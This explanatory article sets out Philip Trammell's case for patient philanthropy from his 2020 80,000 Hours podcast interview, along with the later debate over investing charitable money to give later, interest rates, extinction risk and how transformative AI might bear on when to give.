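# Philip Trammell's case for patient philanthropy on the 80,000 Hours podcast

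## The interview and the question it asked

Patient philanthropy is giving by donors who value a benefit equally whenever it occurs, whether this year or three centuries from now. People usually also use the term for the advice to invest charitable money today and give away a much larger sum later. The economist Philip Trammell presented the idea to a general audience in a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) published on 17 March 2020 as *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good and is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and time can help others most.

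Trammell was then a graduate student in economics and a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists study how to do the most good with limited resources. Robert Wiblin, the director of research at 80,000 Hours, asked most of the questions, and his colleague Howie Lempel joined him. They recorded the episode several months before its release, and Wiblin warned listeners that Trammell would now put plenty of small things differently. COVID-19 had appeared in the meantime, so the hosts later asked him whether the pandemic was the sort of moment a patient donor should be waiting for. He thought it unlikely, because most of the damage would fall within a few years, and governments and less patient donors spend readily on such harms. 80,000 Hours later rebroadcast the episode with a link to the latest version of his paper on the subject.

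Donors usually begin by choosing a cause and then a project within it. Trammell proposed that they first ask whether to give now or later. He compared a donor to a passer-by with money in his wallet. The needy person the passer-by happens to meet is probably not the one, anywhere in the world, who could make the best use of the money, and the present is probably not the best time to give it. US shares have returned more than 7% a year over the past century, a rate at which money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Doing good may also become more expensive over that time, but this and any other reasons for spending now must together outweigh that growth.

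Waiting five or twenty years was a familiar idea, but Trammell believed that people had neglected waits longer than a human lifetime. He thought this was because most people care little about what happens after they die. They plan for retirement and make political choices with months, years or decades in mind, and choices like these shape their intuitions. Few lawyers or economists have had reason to work out how somebody might spend money well several centuries from now.

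He also found it suspicious that effective altruists with quite different causes had all concluded that their own was uniquely pressing. Those working on global poverty observed that the poor were getting richer and that others were quickly taking up the best chances to help. Animal advocates hoped that meat grown without animals was close, and people worried about human extinction saw dangers that needed immediate action. The coincidence justifies a second look at all three claims but refutes none of them, since each rests on its own facts. Lempel offered a more mundane explanation for why people rarely discussed the question. One large funder, Open Philanthropy, now held much of the movement's money and could settle the timing of its grants in private.

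### The simplified case and its terms

The hosts first narrowed the problem. They discussed money before careers, which they left to the last quarter of an hour, because a person cannot save working years for three centuries. They used cash given directly to the world's poorest people as the standard example of doing good now. They also assumed that anyone can invest at a single low-risk rate, although actual investments differ in both return and risk. This assumption fits poorly with the 7% figure, which comes from shares, a risky asset.

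Four quantities carry most of the reasoning. A fifth, the growth rate (g), is simply how fast incomes or the economy grow each year.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (ρ) | The yearly rate at which people value wellbeing less merely because it comes later, to themselves or to their descendants | At 2% a year, 100 units of happiness next year count for about 98 units now |
| Real interest rate (r) | The yearly return on invested money after inflation | At 5%, $100 invested today buys $105 worth of goods in a year, at today's prices |
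| Diminishing returns (η) | How fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer | With η = 1, $100 does half as much for someone on $20,000 a year as for someone on $10,000; with η = 2 it does a quarter as much |
| Philanthropic discount rate (δ) | The yearly chance that invested charitable money comes to nothing, through human extinction, seizure or the managers' drift from the founder's aims | At 1% a year, about 37 funds in 100 would still serve their purpose after a century |

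Impatience and the philanthropic discount rate are easy to mix up because both make a distant benefit count for less in a decision. A patient donor has no impatience, but she still has to account for the philanthropic discount rate, because thieves, governments or wayward trustees could empty her fund and leave nothing to give.

Trammell's case for waiting starts with investment returns, because people's impatience keeps interest rates above the rate at which helping them gets more expensive. He added that later donors will know more, that more influential moments may lie ahead, that uncertainty about long-run returns favours investing, and that today's high interest rates may not last. The three speakers weighed these arguments against the risks to a long-lived fund, the chance that the present is the influential moment, the rising price of skilled labour, work that has to happen in sequence,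 and the possibility that aid or the recruitment of new supporters grows faster than shares.

### Giving now or later before 2020

Effective altruists had argued about the timing of giving before. Trammell recalled a series of blog posts about five years earlier, mostly about global poverty and delays of a decade or so. The entries in the *timing of philanthropy* reading list date from 2012 to 2015, which fits his memory. *Giving now vs. later* (Wise, 2013) collected the reasons for giving sooner. People may grow less generous as they age, and their forecasts of investment returns may be too optimistic. Charities improve partly because donors reward those that can show results, and a visible habit of giving encourages others to give. Some problems are also worth ending early. If the world had eliminated smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977, many people would have avoided the disease.

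The economics of the question was already fairly developed. A common argument for giving at once was that poor people can earn higher returns on a gift than a donor can earn in the market. Christiano (2013) replied in *Giving now vs. later* that this settles little, because money given to the poor eventually grows only as fast as the wider economy. A donor who waits a year gains a year of market returns and loses a year of that slower growth. She should give now only if the good a dollar can do is falling by a larger percentage each year than the difference between the two rates.

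Robin Hanson, an economist and blogger, had argued for waiting longer to give. *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (Alexander, 2013) describes a talk at Berkeley in which he told donors to invest their charitable money and give it away just before they died. His reason was that investment returns had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. A speaker from the charity evaluator GiveWell answered that the cheapest opportunities run out. Childhood vaccination had been the best use of charitable money in the 1960s, but by 2013 about 80% of children were vaccinated and the rest were very hard to reach.

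Alexander then did the calculation himself, expecting to refute Hanson. He compared donating $10,000 immediately with investing it for fifty years and then donating it. If he gave it to Ethiopia immediately and it grew at 5% a year, it would become about $115,000, which he rounded up to $150,000 because people would enjoy the benefits along the way. If he invested it at 7%, it would reach about $300,000. He allowed for the chance of the world ending before he could donate, and found that waiting was still better unless that chance was above roughly 70%. He had very little confidence in the calculation, but could not get it to favor giving immediately.

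Hanson looked beyond fifty years, and beyond a single lifetime, in his *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, which compared compound interest to a hole in space that turns each coin thrown into it into a million coins for strangers on the far side. His real example was Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston to invest for 200 years. After inflation, the two funds had grown 35-fold and 76-fold by 1990. Hanson wondered why nobody had copied Franklin. One reason may be that this growth works out at only about 2% a year, far below the return on shares that makes such plans look attractive.

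### The dispute over novelty

In the interview, Trammell credited Hanson and claimed only that nobody had built a reasonably formal model of saving over centuries. Five months later, Daniel (2020) posted *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asking what researchers had discovered since 2015. Tobias Baumann replied that the recent work on patience was a significant contribution but not a new idea, and pointed to Hanson and Franklin. Michael Dickens traced the underlying theory of saving to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, but thought it was new to argue that most people discount the future too heavily and that patient donors should compensate by holding their money back. Carl Shulman disagreed, writing that people had discussed that argument since before effective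 altruism existed and that Hanson had been a particularly devoted advocate of it.

Trammell answered by distinguishing his condition for investing from Hanson's. As far as he knew, Hanson had recommended investing whenever the interest rate was positive, or whenever it was higher than the growth rate. Trammell's condition, at least for donors who want to raise people's consumption, was that part of the interest rate should come from the beneficiaries' impatience. Suppose people are not impatient, incomes grow by 2% a year and η is 2. The interest rate would then be about 4%, which meets both of Hanson's conditions. But each dollar would also do about 4% less good every year because its recipients would be richer, so the donor would gain nothing by waiting. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the interest rate is negative. With 1% impatience, η at 1 and incomes shrinking by 2% a year, the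 interest rate would be about minus 1%. The fund would lose about 1% of its value each year, but each dollar in it would do about 2% more good.

Shulman then said that the point about impatience was already in use by 2012. He remembered discussions between 2008 and 2012 of the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that set impatience at only 0.1% a year. Critics had objected that such a low figure would require society to save nearly everything it earned; one of them, Partha Dasgupta, put the share at 97.5%. Shulman recalled that people concluded in private that a patient donor should save unless she had an extraordinary short-term opportunity, and he cited his own 2012 blog post as evidence. Trammell read the post and found that it made a different claim, about how much a government that did not discount the future would invest. He pointed out that such a government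 might also redistribute more, which leaves open what a donor with a fixed budget should do first. Shulman answered that he had cited the post to show what people were thinking at the time, and that nobody had published the whole discussion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, remembered Christiano making the point about impatience at a weekend meeting in 2014, though he was unsure of the year.

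Both men may well be right. Nobody in the thread produced an earlier text that states Trammell's condition for donors, but two people independently remembered hearing it. Trammell called it a "really basic idea" and said he wanted to know whom to cite. In her undated post *Give Later*, the economist Eva Vivalt reasons in much the same way from the textbook formula for interest rates, and says her arguments are not novel. So Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, is too generous in crediting Trammell with originating patient philanthropy, though Trammell did work out the argument in detail and make it widely known.

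### What "patient" means, and how much Trammell claimed

Trammell was more cautious than the episode's publicity. On the day of release, Pablo (2020) shared the episode on the Forum under the title *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*. Wiblin's introduction called it possibly one of the biggest ideas to come out of effective altruism. In the interview, Trammell said that he did not want to minimise present injustices, that somebody should keep taking the cheapest opportunities to help and to learn, and that his view was tentative.

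Trammell later made the claim more precise in a Forum comment. He wrote that people should delay spending on global poverty and health "on the current margin", and denied that the ideal total for today is zero. The margin is the next dollar, given what everyone else already spends. Because of diminishing returns, the first million dollars a year for malaria nets does far more good than the thousandth. If other donors are already paying for the best projects, one patient donor might be right to invest everything she has, but it would be a disaster if all of them did the same.

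A second misunderstanding comes from the word "patient". *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), the working paper behind the interview, applies it to a donor with little or no impatience. The paper then investigates whether such a donor should invest or spend, and concludes that under standard assumptions she should invest most of her resources in most circumstances. On the podcast, and in much of the discussion afterwards, "patient philanthropy" came to mean investing to give later. Forum users later pointed out the slip, and one admitted to having made it himself. The distinction matters because a donor who cares equally about every century may want to spend at once if she expects AI to transform the world within ten years, while an ordinary saver who cares only about his own retirement invests for decades. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours added a further sense with "patient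 longtermism", the view that the most influential moments for shaping the far future are still to come. The EA Forum's *Patient altruism* page dates an essay on the subject to August 2020.

Trammell's case depends on the moral premise that we should care equally about the distant future. When a listener asked him on the Forum what would follow if that premise were mistaken, he agreed that patient philanthropy would then be a bad idea.

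Much of the paper concerns a case the interview barely touches, in which a donor shares a cause with less patient funders. They may spend more if she saves and less if she spends, so she has to plan around them. Trammell found that she often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to subsidise their future spending and so get them to spend more slowly. Her relative gain from doing this is greatest when her share of the total money is smallest. The podcast includes only a brief suggestion that patient donors might promise to match other people's gifts in twenty years' time. Trammell (2021) developed the analysis in a formal paper, in which patient funders again invest all their money for long periods. The podcast argument mostly considers a single donor, whose gain from waiting depends on how fast her money grows and how fast the cost of helping people rises.

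## Why investment returns may outrun the cost of helping people

Money invested at 7% a year grows roughly a thousandfold in one century and about 750,000-fold in two. At 5%, the rate Wiblin and colleagues used to introduce the episode, it grows only about 130-fold in one century and 17,000-fold in two.

Wiblin doubted the higher figure because estimates of long-run returns usually come from stock markets that still exist and leave out markets such as Russia's and Germany's, where investors at some point lost nearly everything. Trammell accepted that this survivorship bias inflates the American record. He added that returns and growth had been falling in rich countries, and that he had used a lower rate in his paper. But he thought patient investors might beat the market, because they can borrow to invest and sit through crashes, and a large fund can buy assets that small investors cannot.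 *Should patient philanthropists invest differently*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether patience justifies more risk. The economist Robert Merton proved that, if returns in one period are independent of returns in the next, an investor's patience makes no difference to how she should divide her money between safe and risky assets. Long-term savers can take more risk mainly because they expect future salaries, which a charitable fund lacks, to cushion their losses.

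A later Forum post, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, uses 5.2%, the average after-inflation return on shares worldwide over about 125 years. At that rate, money grows about 160-fold in a century, less than a fifth of the growth at 7%.

### Impatience and the interest rate

Even 160-fold overstates how much more good the donor can do, because helping people costs more as they get richer. Trammell used a simple example to show how impatience keeps investments growing faster than this cost.

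Suppose an investment pays 6%, so a dollar now becomes $1.06 next year. People adjust their saving until they value a dollar now and $1.06 next year equally. Suppose also that they will be richer next year, so it will take $1.04 to add as much to their wellbeing as a dollar adds now. The other two cents must be what they demand for waiting, so their impatience is 2% a year. If it were 3%, they would require $1.07.

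A donor who does not mind when the benefit occurs can keep those two cents. If she invests her dollar for a year, helping becomes 4% more expensive, but she can still do about 2% more good than if she had given the dollar immediately. Over a century at these rates, her money grows about 340-fold, but the good it can do grows about sevenfold.

Growth of 2% a year and an η of 2 would produce the 4% rise in cost. The interest rate is the sum of impatience and this rise:

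r = ρ + ηg, or 6% = 2% + (2 × 2%)

Economists call this the Ramsey formula. A perfectly patient donor therefore gains ρ a year by waiting, minus the yearly chance that her fund ends up achieving nothing. Trammell thought people's neglect of their descendants might raise ρ even more than their impatience within their own lives.

Some economists doubt that people are impatient in this sense, and think they prefer money sooner only because later payments are less certain. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018) had already set out the argument from impatience, dividing a 7% return into a 5% rise in cost and 2% impatience. (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference", economists' term for impatience.) A reader asked why financial advisers ask clients about risk but never about impatience. Trammell replied that if his argument failed, it would most likely be because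 people are not impatient in this sense. On balance he thought they were, partly because one study had found that impatience explained more of the variation in retirement saving than attitudes to risk did. He also suggested that advisers learn about it indirectly when they ask how much a client wants to have by age 65.

Another reader pointed out that safe investments have sometimes lost money after inflation. This objection is harder to answer, because the formula describes a safe return, and much of the return on shares is compensation for risk. If incomes grow by 2%, η is 1 and safe investments pay 1%, the formula implies that people aren't impatient. A donor could still earn more from shares, but only by taking risks that other people avoid.

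### The 279-year example

To show how far the argument extends, Trammell chose a deliberately bad use for the money. A donor can give to the world's poorest people today, or invest and eventually give to ordinary investors in rich countries. He assumed that poor countries would completely catch up in the meantime, so nobody would be poor by today's standards. If the fund grows by 4.4% a year and investors' incomes grow by 2%, then after 279 years the fund is about 165,000 times larger and investors are about 250 times richer than they are today. He calculated that giving them the fund at that point would do more good than giving the original sum to the poorest people now.

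The result depends on η, and Trammell did not give his value for it in the interview. With η at 1, a dollar does 1/250 as much good for the future investors as for investors today, so the fund would do about 660 times as much good as a gift to investors now. But the poorest people need money far more than today's investors do. Somebody living on $2 a day has a hundredth of the income of an investor with $73,000 a year. The table shows how long the fund would take to match an immediate gift to the poorer person, assuming the growth rates in Trammell's example.

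| η | Yearly gain from waiting | Years until the fund matches a gift to the poor today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | About 200 |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | About 290 |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | About 520 |
| 2 | 0.3% | About 2,700 |

With this income gap, Trammell's figure of 279 years would fit an η of about 1.2. If η is above roughly 2.2, the fund never catches up. The interest rate is the same in every row, so a higher η means less of it comes from impatience and more from rising incomes.

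Trammell acknowledged that his example assumes utilitarianism, which counts only the total amount of wellbeing, and that it fails for anyone who gives extra moral weight to the worst off. He said it also fails if money stops improving people's lives beyond some level of wealth. He thought there was enough doubt about that for the argument to hold, since future people might discover expensive ways to produce a great deal of wellbeing, such as a harmless drug. Most of the expected value of waiting would then come from that unlikely case. He hoped the money would go to the injustices and disasters of later centuries, and used rich recipients only to show that the argument could hold even if there were none.

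### A growing share of the world's wealth

For some purposes, a donor's share of the world's wealth matters more than the amount she has. Political campaigners compete with other people who are also getting richer, and the supply of land is fixed. The economist Thomas Piketty popularized the observation that the return on capital tends to exceed economic growth, or r > g. Wiblin calculated that if the difference is two percentage points a year, an investor's share of world wealth grows about 52-fold in 200 years, far less than 750,000-fold.

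Lempel worried that the most patient group might end up controlling much of the economy. Trammell agreed that this was a danger to everyone who did not share that group's values, and saw it as a reason for people with other values to save too.

Trammell used land to illustrate the price of influence over the distant future. A buyer can purchase a plot outright and sell a hundred-year lease on it for about 90% of the purchase price, so control of the land after the lease ends costs only about 10%. If the same proportions held for the following century, control from year 200 onwards would cost about 1%. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found that buyers pay over 10% less for a hundred-year lease than for permanent ownership of the same property. They concluded that households discount payments a century away at less than 2.6% a year. A donor who bought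 land and leased out its first century would therefore earn far less than the usual return on shares. Trammell doubted that land was the best investment and used the lease mainly to show how lending works.

He also suspected that the chance to save on such terms might not last. If patient people keep investing while others spend, they will own a growing share of the world's wealth. Interest rates will then come to reflect their preferences, and the reward for patience will shrink towards zero. Wiblin found it odd to call an opportunity fleeting when interest rates had been high for 5,000 years. Trammell replied that ancient investors could expect raiders to take their property every few years, whereas modern property might be secure enough for patient funds to survive and grow until they owned much of the world's wealth. He did not think this especially likely, and it would take a long time.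 Even if a $10 billion fund's share of world wealth rose 52-fold, it would hold the equivalent of $520 billion today, well under 1% of the total.

### Catch-up growth and the benefits of aid

The formula applies to people who can borrow and lend freely, which the poorest people often cannot do. A farmer with an excellent use for $500 may be unable to borrow it, so incomes in a poor region can grow faster than the interest rate. In that case, a donor's money grows more slowly than the cost of helping while she waits.

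Trammell accepted this for waits of a few years. But once a region has caught up, its people get richer no faster than everyone else. He also doubted that helping people had become more expensive so far. GiveWell had once estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, saved a life for about $3,400, and by the time of the interview it was recommending another charity at about $2,000 per life. In December 2025 Bouchard cited a higher GiveWell range of $3,000 to $5,500, but inflation and changes in method make the figures hard to compare.

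The 5.2% return comes from a simple model of gifts to the global poor. In *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a gift of s dollars, invested for t years and then given to people whose income today is y, raises their wellbeing by

ln(1 + (s/y) × ((1 + r)/(1 + g))^t)

If utility is logarithmic in income (η = 1), the benefit of a gift grows with time whenever the investment return, r, exceeds the growth rate of recipients' incomes, g. Income at the 10th percentile of the world's population has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years. At a 5.2% return, a small gift would therefore do about 2.5% more good for each year of waiting, or about twelve times as much after a century.

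GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59, which cuts the gain to just under 1% a year, so a century of waiting multiplies the good done by less than three. The gain depends just as much on consumption growth. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, recommends in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* that GiveWell assume growth of 3.3% a year. At that rate, with η at 1.59, the cost of helping rises by about 5.3% a year, slightly faster than the investment grows. A donor who accepts these figures for η, consumption growth and the investment return gains nothing by waiting while growth stays that high.

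There is also a best date to give when η exceeds 1, a result worked out after a reader questioned the post's logarithmic assumption. Even an unlimited gift can add only so much to a person's wellbeing, and it adds less the richer she already is. So once the fund is large compared with its recipients' incomes, further growth in the fund cannot make up for growth in their incomes. The best date is later when there are more people to help, because the donor can spread her money more thinly.

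This also answers a listener who asked on the Forum whether Trammell's logic meant investing forever. Trammell replied that once a fund is large enough, spending half of it would make people so much richer that the other half would do far less for them. From then on, its managers should spend some of the money and invest some. He thought spending should begin after about fifty years for a narrow cause with one other funder who is equally rich but impatient. For raising people's consumption in general, the wait might be a thousand years, and he admitted that a fund would probably never last that long.

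Wiblin raised the possibility that aid itself compounds. A healthier or better educated child earns more as an adult, and her own children start out better off. Trammell answered that to beat investing, these benefits would have to grow faster than the interest rate for as long as the fund lasted. If they did, a school built several centuries ago would by now account for most of its region's economy. He expected, as Christiano had, that after the first improvement the benefit would grow only as fast as the economy, because people spend most of their extra income.

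That first improvement can be very large. David T, commenting on Bouchard's post, cited cash transfer trials in which families bought metal roofs and no longer had to pay to replace thatch, which gave them a return of at least 19% a year. If a family reinvested everything at 20% for ten years and then earned only 2%, a fund growing at 5.2% would take about 53 years to overtake the family's total. Another commenter, groundsloth, replied that parents in poor countries pass on only part of an income gain to their children, which would shorten the time. David T answered that they pass on more than parents in rich countries do, and that the people helped along the way count as much as their grandchildren. His second point matters because comparing final sums leaves out everything a family enjoys in the meantime.

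Costs can also rise because a fund may want to hire scientists or policy experts, whose pay has been rising faster than average. Trammell thought wages in general would grow at about the rate of the economy, more slowly than investments. Lempel pressed him on services, where pay might rise much faster because productivity hardly improves. Trammell conceded that a donor who needs such workers should hire them while they are cheap. Lempel added that this would apply only if the workers were nearly impossible to replace, since otherwise the donor could buy something else.

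### Bouchard's two arguments

In December 2025 Bouchard challenged the premise by comparing what a donor and the recipients could do with the same money. A donor with $10 billion could give it in cash to poor people, who could put it in a share index fund at 7% and own $8.68 trillion in a century. Or the donor could invest it in the same fund and give them the proceeds in 2126. The second plan gives the recipients no more money, and the first lets them spend it whenever they need it. Bouchard argued that if they choose food and medicine over shares, it is probably because those do them more good.

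Trammell replied that the recipients would in practice save too little. A donor should do what is best for people and their descendants, he wrote, "which is to be more patient than they prefer." Groundsloth similarly argued that the people who will need help most in a century have not been born, that their ancestors would spend much of the money first, and that nobody knows who those ancestors are. Bouchard considered it paternalistic to withhold money from poor people because they would spend it. The two sides disagree about whose preferences should count. In Trammell's model, the donor gains by waiting only because living people value the future less than she does, so she cannot get that gain while following their wishes. Someone who thinks living people may decide for their descendants will reject the plan even if the figures are right.

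Bouchard also argued that saving a life could become more expensive. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion would save about 1,818,000 people today. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, as it does in America. The $8.68 trillion would then save only 1,157,000 people, or 36% fewer.

The calculation implies that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year for a hundred years. It also requires average incomes in the poorest countries to grow about 80-fold, whereas growth of 2.62% a year would raise them only 13-fold. At that slower rate, with a 5.2% return and η at 1.59, the cost per life might reach about $340,000, and the fund would save about 4.7 million people. If the countries reached American incomes and the fund earned only 5.2%, it would save only about 210,000. These results support Bouchard's acknowledgement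 that the comparison was highly sensitive to growth in poor countries.

Trammell did not dispute that giving now might be better than waiting exactly a hundred years. He claimed only that giving at some later date would probably be better than giving now, and that this would hold until patient donors supplied a large share of the money for the people they wanted to help. Bouchard's figures don't refute this claim, but it is harder to test because it specifies no date, and a donor has to choose one. Groundsloth thought the argument needed only some large region to stay poor because of bad government, and Bouchard asked whether that would still be likely after 200 or 300 years.

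In a separate Forum discussion, Trammell worked through such a case. A country is stagnant, its people together have one unit of welfare a year, and without help this will continue for 200 years. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting growth that immediately and permanently doubles their welfare. If the donor instead invests the money at 7% for a century, she will have $868 million and, he supposed, a 4% chance of success. Giving now produces an average of 2 extra units of welfare (1% of 200), while waiting produces 4 (4% of the 100 that remain).

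He made up the probabilities as an illustration, and a fourfold better chance is a cautious guess at what 868 times the money would achieve. The length of the stagnation matters more. If the country would have started growing on its own after 120 years, giving now would produce 1.2 units and waiting 0.8. With his probabilities, waiting is better only if the country would otherwise stay poor for more than about 133 years. David T thought few places would stay poor that long, and noted that even Burkina Faso, poor and troubled by conflict, had for long periods grown about as fast as American shares.

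## Better knowledge, more important moments and the exception for AI

Even a fund that barely grew might do more good later if its managers had learned better ways to spend it. Wiblin and colleagues gave the example of a donor two hundred years ago, who could not have known that handing out mosquito nets was a good idea because people did not yet know about germs.

Trammell asked whether donors over the past thousand years would have done more good by spending their money at the time or by investing it for thoughtful people to spend today. He expected most listeners to wish the donors had invested it, and concluded that we should trust our successors in the same way. Recent research also supported waiting. Development economics was only a few decades old, and its practitioners had already changed their minds several times about how much to rely on randomised trials. Donors had only recently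 begun to care about farmed animals, and few people had studied how to influence the distant future.

Lempel was less sure that past donors would have spent badly. He thought a donor with a global or long-term outlook in the 1950s, 60s or 70s might well have chosen to prevent nuclear war or eliminate smallpox. Trammell suspected that this judgment relied on hindsight, since we now know who was right, but a donor at the time would have had to pick them out from everyone else with a plan. He agreed that there were arguments on both sides and that he could not quantify the answer. Smallpox is the harder example for him because doctors already had a vaccine that worked and people were dying every year, so a donor who waited for better knowledge would have gained little and let those deaths happen.

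Lempel also offered some evidence for Trammell's view. Like many effective altruists, he had changed his priorities within a decade, from global health and poverty towards the long-term future. People who have changed their minds that much should expect to change them again, though this favours waiting only if their later views are better.

Trammell conceded that waiting to learn more must stop being worthwhile at some point. If a hundred years passed without any discovery that overturned donors' priorities, perhaps they should start giving. Mathematicians who work on optimal stopping study when to stop searching and commit to a choice, and he hoped somebody would apply their models to philanthropy.

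Someone also has to fund the research. Trammell thought research that made all later giving, say, 1% more effective resembled an investment, but that donors should still check whether its return beat the interest rate. If they need an answer in a hundred years and the research takes twenty, they can start in year eighty with far more money. Research into when to give is different, because its results could change the schedule. Wiblin teased Trammell that this was his own field, and Trammell admitted he had never calculated whether his work beat investing.

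On the Forum, a listener argued that learning could also count against a patient fund. Later thinkers might reject longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority, and a fund locked into that view would then be a big mistake. Trammell accepted this. The size of the mistake depends on how tightly the founder binds the managers. If they are free to change course, they could spend the money on people alive at the time, but they could also drift from good aims.

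### The hinge of history

Patient donors may also be waiting for a moment when money has unusual influence. The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live at the hinge of history, because what people do in the next few centuries will settle whether humanity survives. Trammell preferred to speak of "hingeyness", which rises and falls. It was high during a decisive battle in the Second World War, and when an early church council ruled on whether Christians had to be circumcised, which affected billions of people. John Adams foresaw that the institutions he was helping to set up in America would govern much of the world for thousands of years. Future examples might include a convention that writes a world constitution after a third world war.

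For Trammell, such a moment must have lasting effects, and people must be able to foresee roughly what their actions will do. An election doesn't qualify if the next one can reverse its effects, and neither does a butterfly's wingbeat that causes a storm, because the butterfly can't foresee the storm.

The philosopher William MacAskill had recently doubted that this century is the most influential in history, in a 2019 post called *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* As Wiblin summarised it, humanity might last another million centuries, so we should start by giving this one a one-in-a-million chance. Evidence might raise that to one in a thousand or even one in a hundred, but people are biased towards thinking their own time is special, so they should never become confident that it is.

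Toby Ord and Carl Shulman replied that earlier centuries deserve a higher starting probability, because people alive now can influence every later century, while those in the last century can influence almost nothing. Lempel added that any century might bring a catastrophe that permanently ends human influence. Wiblin thought these points might justify starting at about 1% and ending at perhaps 10% after looking at the evidence. Trammell agreed that the starting probabilities should not all be equal, but saw no strong reason here to think a patient donor could do far more now than in a thousand years. He is right if the risk of such a catastrophe is small. At a 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years, so the risk only slightly reduces the expected importance of later moments. At a risk of one in six per century, that chance falls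 to about 16%.

Trammell called the question of whether this is the most important century "kind of a red herring", because neither answer settles what to do with the money. If the next 400 years were all equally pivotal, a donor could still invest for 350 of them and have vastly more to spend before the period ended. Spending now is justified only if this year or this decade stands out. But a fund's founder only has to compare the present with the times the fund can expect to reach, since theft or drifting values will probably end it within some centuries. It may be enough for this century to be the most important of the next ten.

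His advice on COVID-19 follows the same reasoning. He thought patient donors should wait until they were rich enough to pay for much better preparation against similar crises, or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects, rather than spend just because a crisis was severe.

### A known risk of extinction

Trammell argued that interest rates should rise if everyone recognises an important moment. For example, factions fighting over a world constitution would borrow heavily to hire lobbyists, so lenders could charge more. A donor might still do better by lending than by joining the fight.

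He made the same argument about extinction. Suppose everybody knows that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year. People will then want about 1% more next year for giving up a dollar now, because they may not be there to collect. In the earlier example, with 2% impatience and a 4% rise in the cost of helping, the interest rate rises from 6% to about 7%. The donor runs an extra 1% risk of achieving nothing, but the extra interest roughly compensates her for it. She still gains about 2% a year from other people's impatience.

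A listener on the Forum objected that at this rate humanity would have less than a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, and asked how investing for so long could make sense. Trammell replied that the result still holds. Over 300 years, the extra interest makes the fund about twenty times larger, which roughly offsets the one-in-twenty chance that anyone is left to use it.

He said he should have explained the conditions more carefully in the interview. The argument works for a donor who plans to spend on something other than preventing extinction. It also works if her money can only reduce the danger for a short time, and a similar danger will need similar spending later. It can fail if she can reduce the yearly risk permanently, because people then benefit every year afterward, and waiting exposes them to the higher risk in the meantime. In the interview, Trammell suggested that a high risk of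 extinction feels like such a strong reason to act because people assume they can do something about it. If the danger came from cosmic rays that nobody could block, a risk of 1% a year would make little difference to when a donor should give.

Investors must also notice the risk for interest rates to reflect it. Wiblin asked whether rates had jumped during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Trammell thought they had not risen much, because few people knew how dangerous it was. Wiblin doubted that knowing would have made much difference, since a rich person cannot usefully spend a fortune in a week. Trammell still expected several years of high risk to push people towards spending. A donor who sees a danger that other investors overlook gets no extra interest for it. With 2% impatience, she can keep waiting if she puts the risk at 1% a year, but above about 2% she should stop.

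### The exception for AI

Wiblin then asked about people who expected AI to transform society within a couple of decades. Trammell agreed that they should spend a lot now if the probability was high enough, and thought Wiblin had understated their case. AI might cause a catastrophe that money could help prevent, or it might make everyone so rich that later donors would have no problems left to solve. Money saved for later would be useless in either case.

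He also saw ways AI could favour saving. It could raise the interest rate and let donors do more with each dollar. Better monitoring could protect property from theft, and AI might help institutions keep to their founders' aims for a very long time. He called all this speculative. On balance, he accepted that anyone who expects transformative AI within roughly the next decade has "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it is expected later than that, he thought the choice between spending and waiting was ambiguous again.

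That was in 2019, and the decade he had in mind ran to about 2030. In 2025, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had really changed his view and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

Transformative AI may matter even if it arrives later. Suppose a donor thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years, with the same risk each year until it does. That risk is nearly 3% a year. If AI's arrival would make saved money worthless, this is equivalent to a nearly 3% yearly chance of losing the fund, which exceeds the 2% gain from impatience in Trammell's example. The result changes if money keeps its value after AI arrives, or if AI shares rise enough beforehand to make up for the risk.

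### Patience and spending on the long term

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who helped run a scholars' programme in Oxford, argued on the Forum that being patient does little to settle when longtermists should spend. He wrote that most of the movement's spending is already investment from the movement's point of view, because it pays for research, books, training and recruitment that should bring in more money and more capable people later. He thought the resources devoted to longtermism had grown far faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years.

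The date of the critical moment mainly affects what to fund. A donor who expects it within decades might prepare for a particular danger, such as an engineered pandemic. One who expects it much later can choose projects that tie up resources for longer, such as improving voting systems or reducing corruption. Cotton-Barratt guessed that some of these might return ten times their cost in twenty years and a thousand times in sixty, or about 12% a year. He favoured spending more now in both cases, but was slightly more sympathetic to saving when the donor expects the moment soon, because others were already taking many of the best urgent opportunities.

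A commenter pointed out that such returns count only if later longtermists control the resources. A family that buys a metal roof with a cash gift eventually passes the money on to people who spend it like anyone else, while a new longtermist might invest it again. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the resources had to end up with people as thoughtful as the donor's future self, but did not know how hard that would be. Trammell had similarly said in the interview that recruits had to be willing to go on investing, and that a movement that merely diverted them from other good work would gain less than it seemed.

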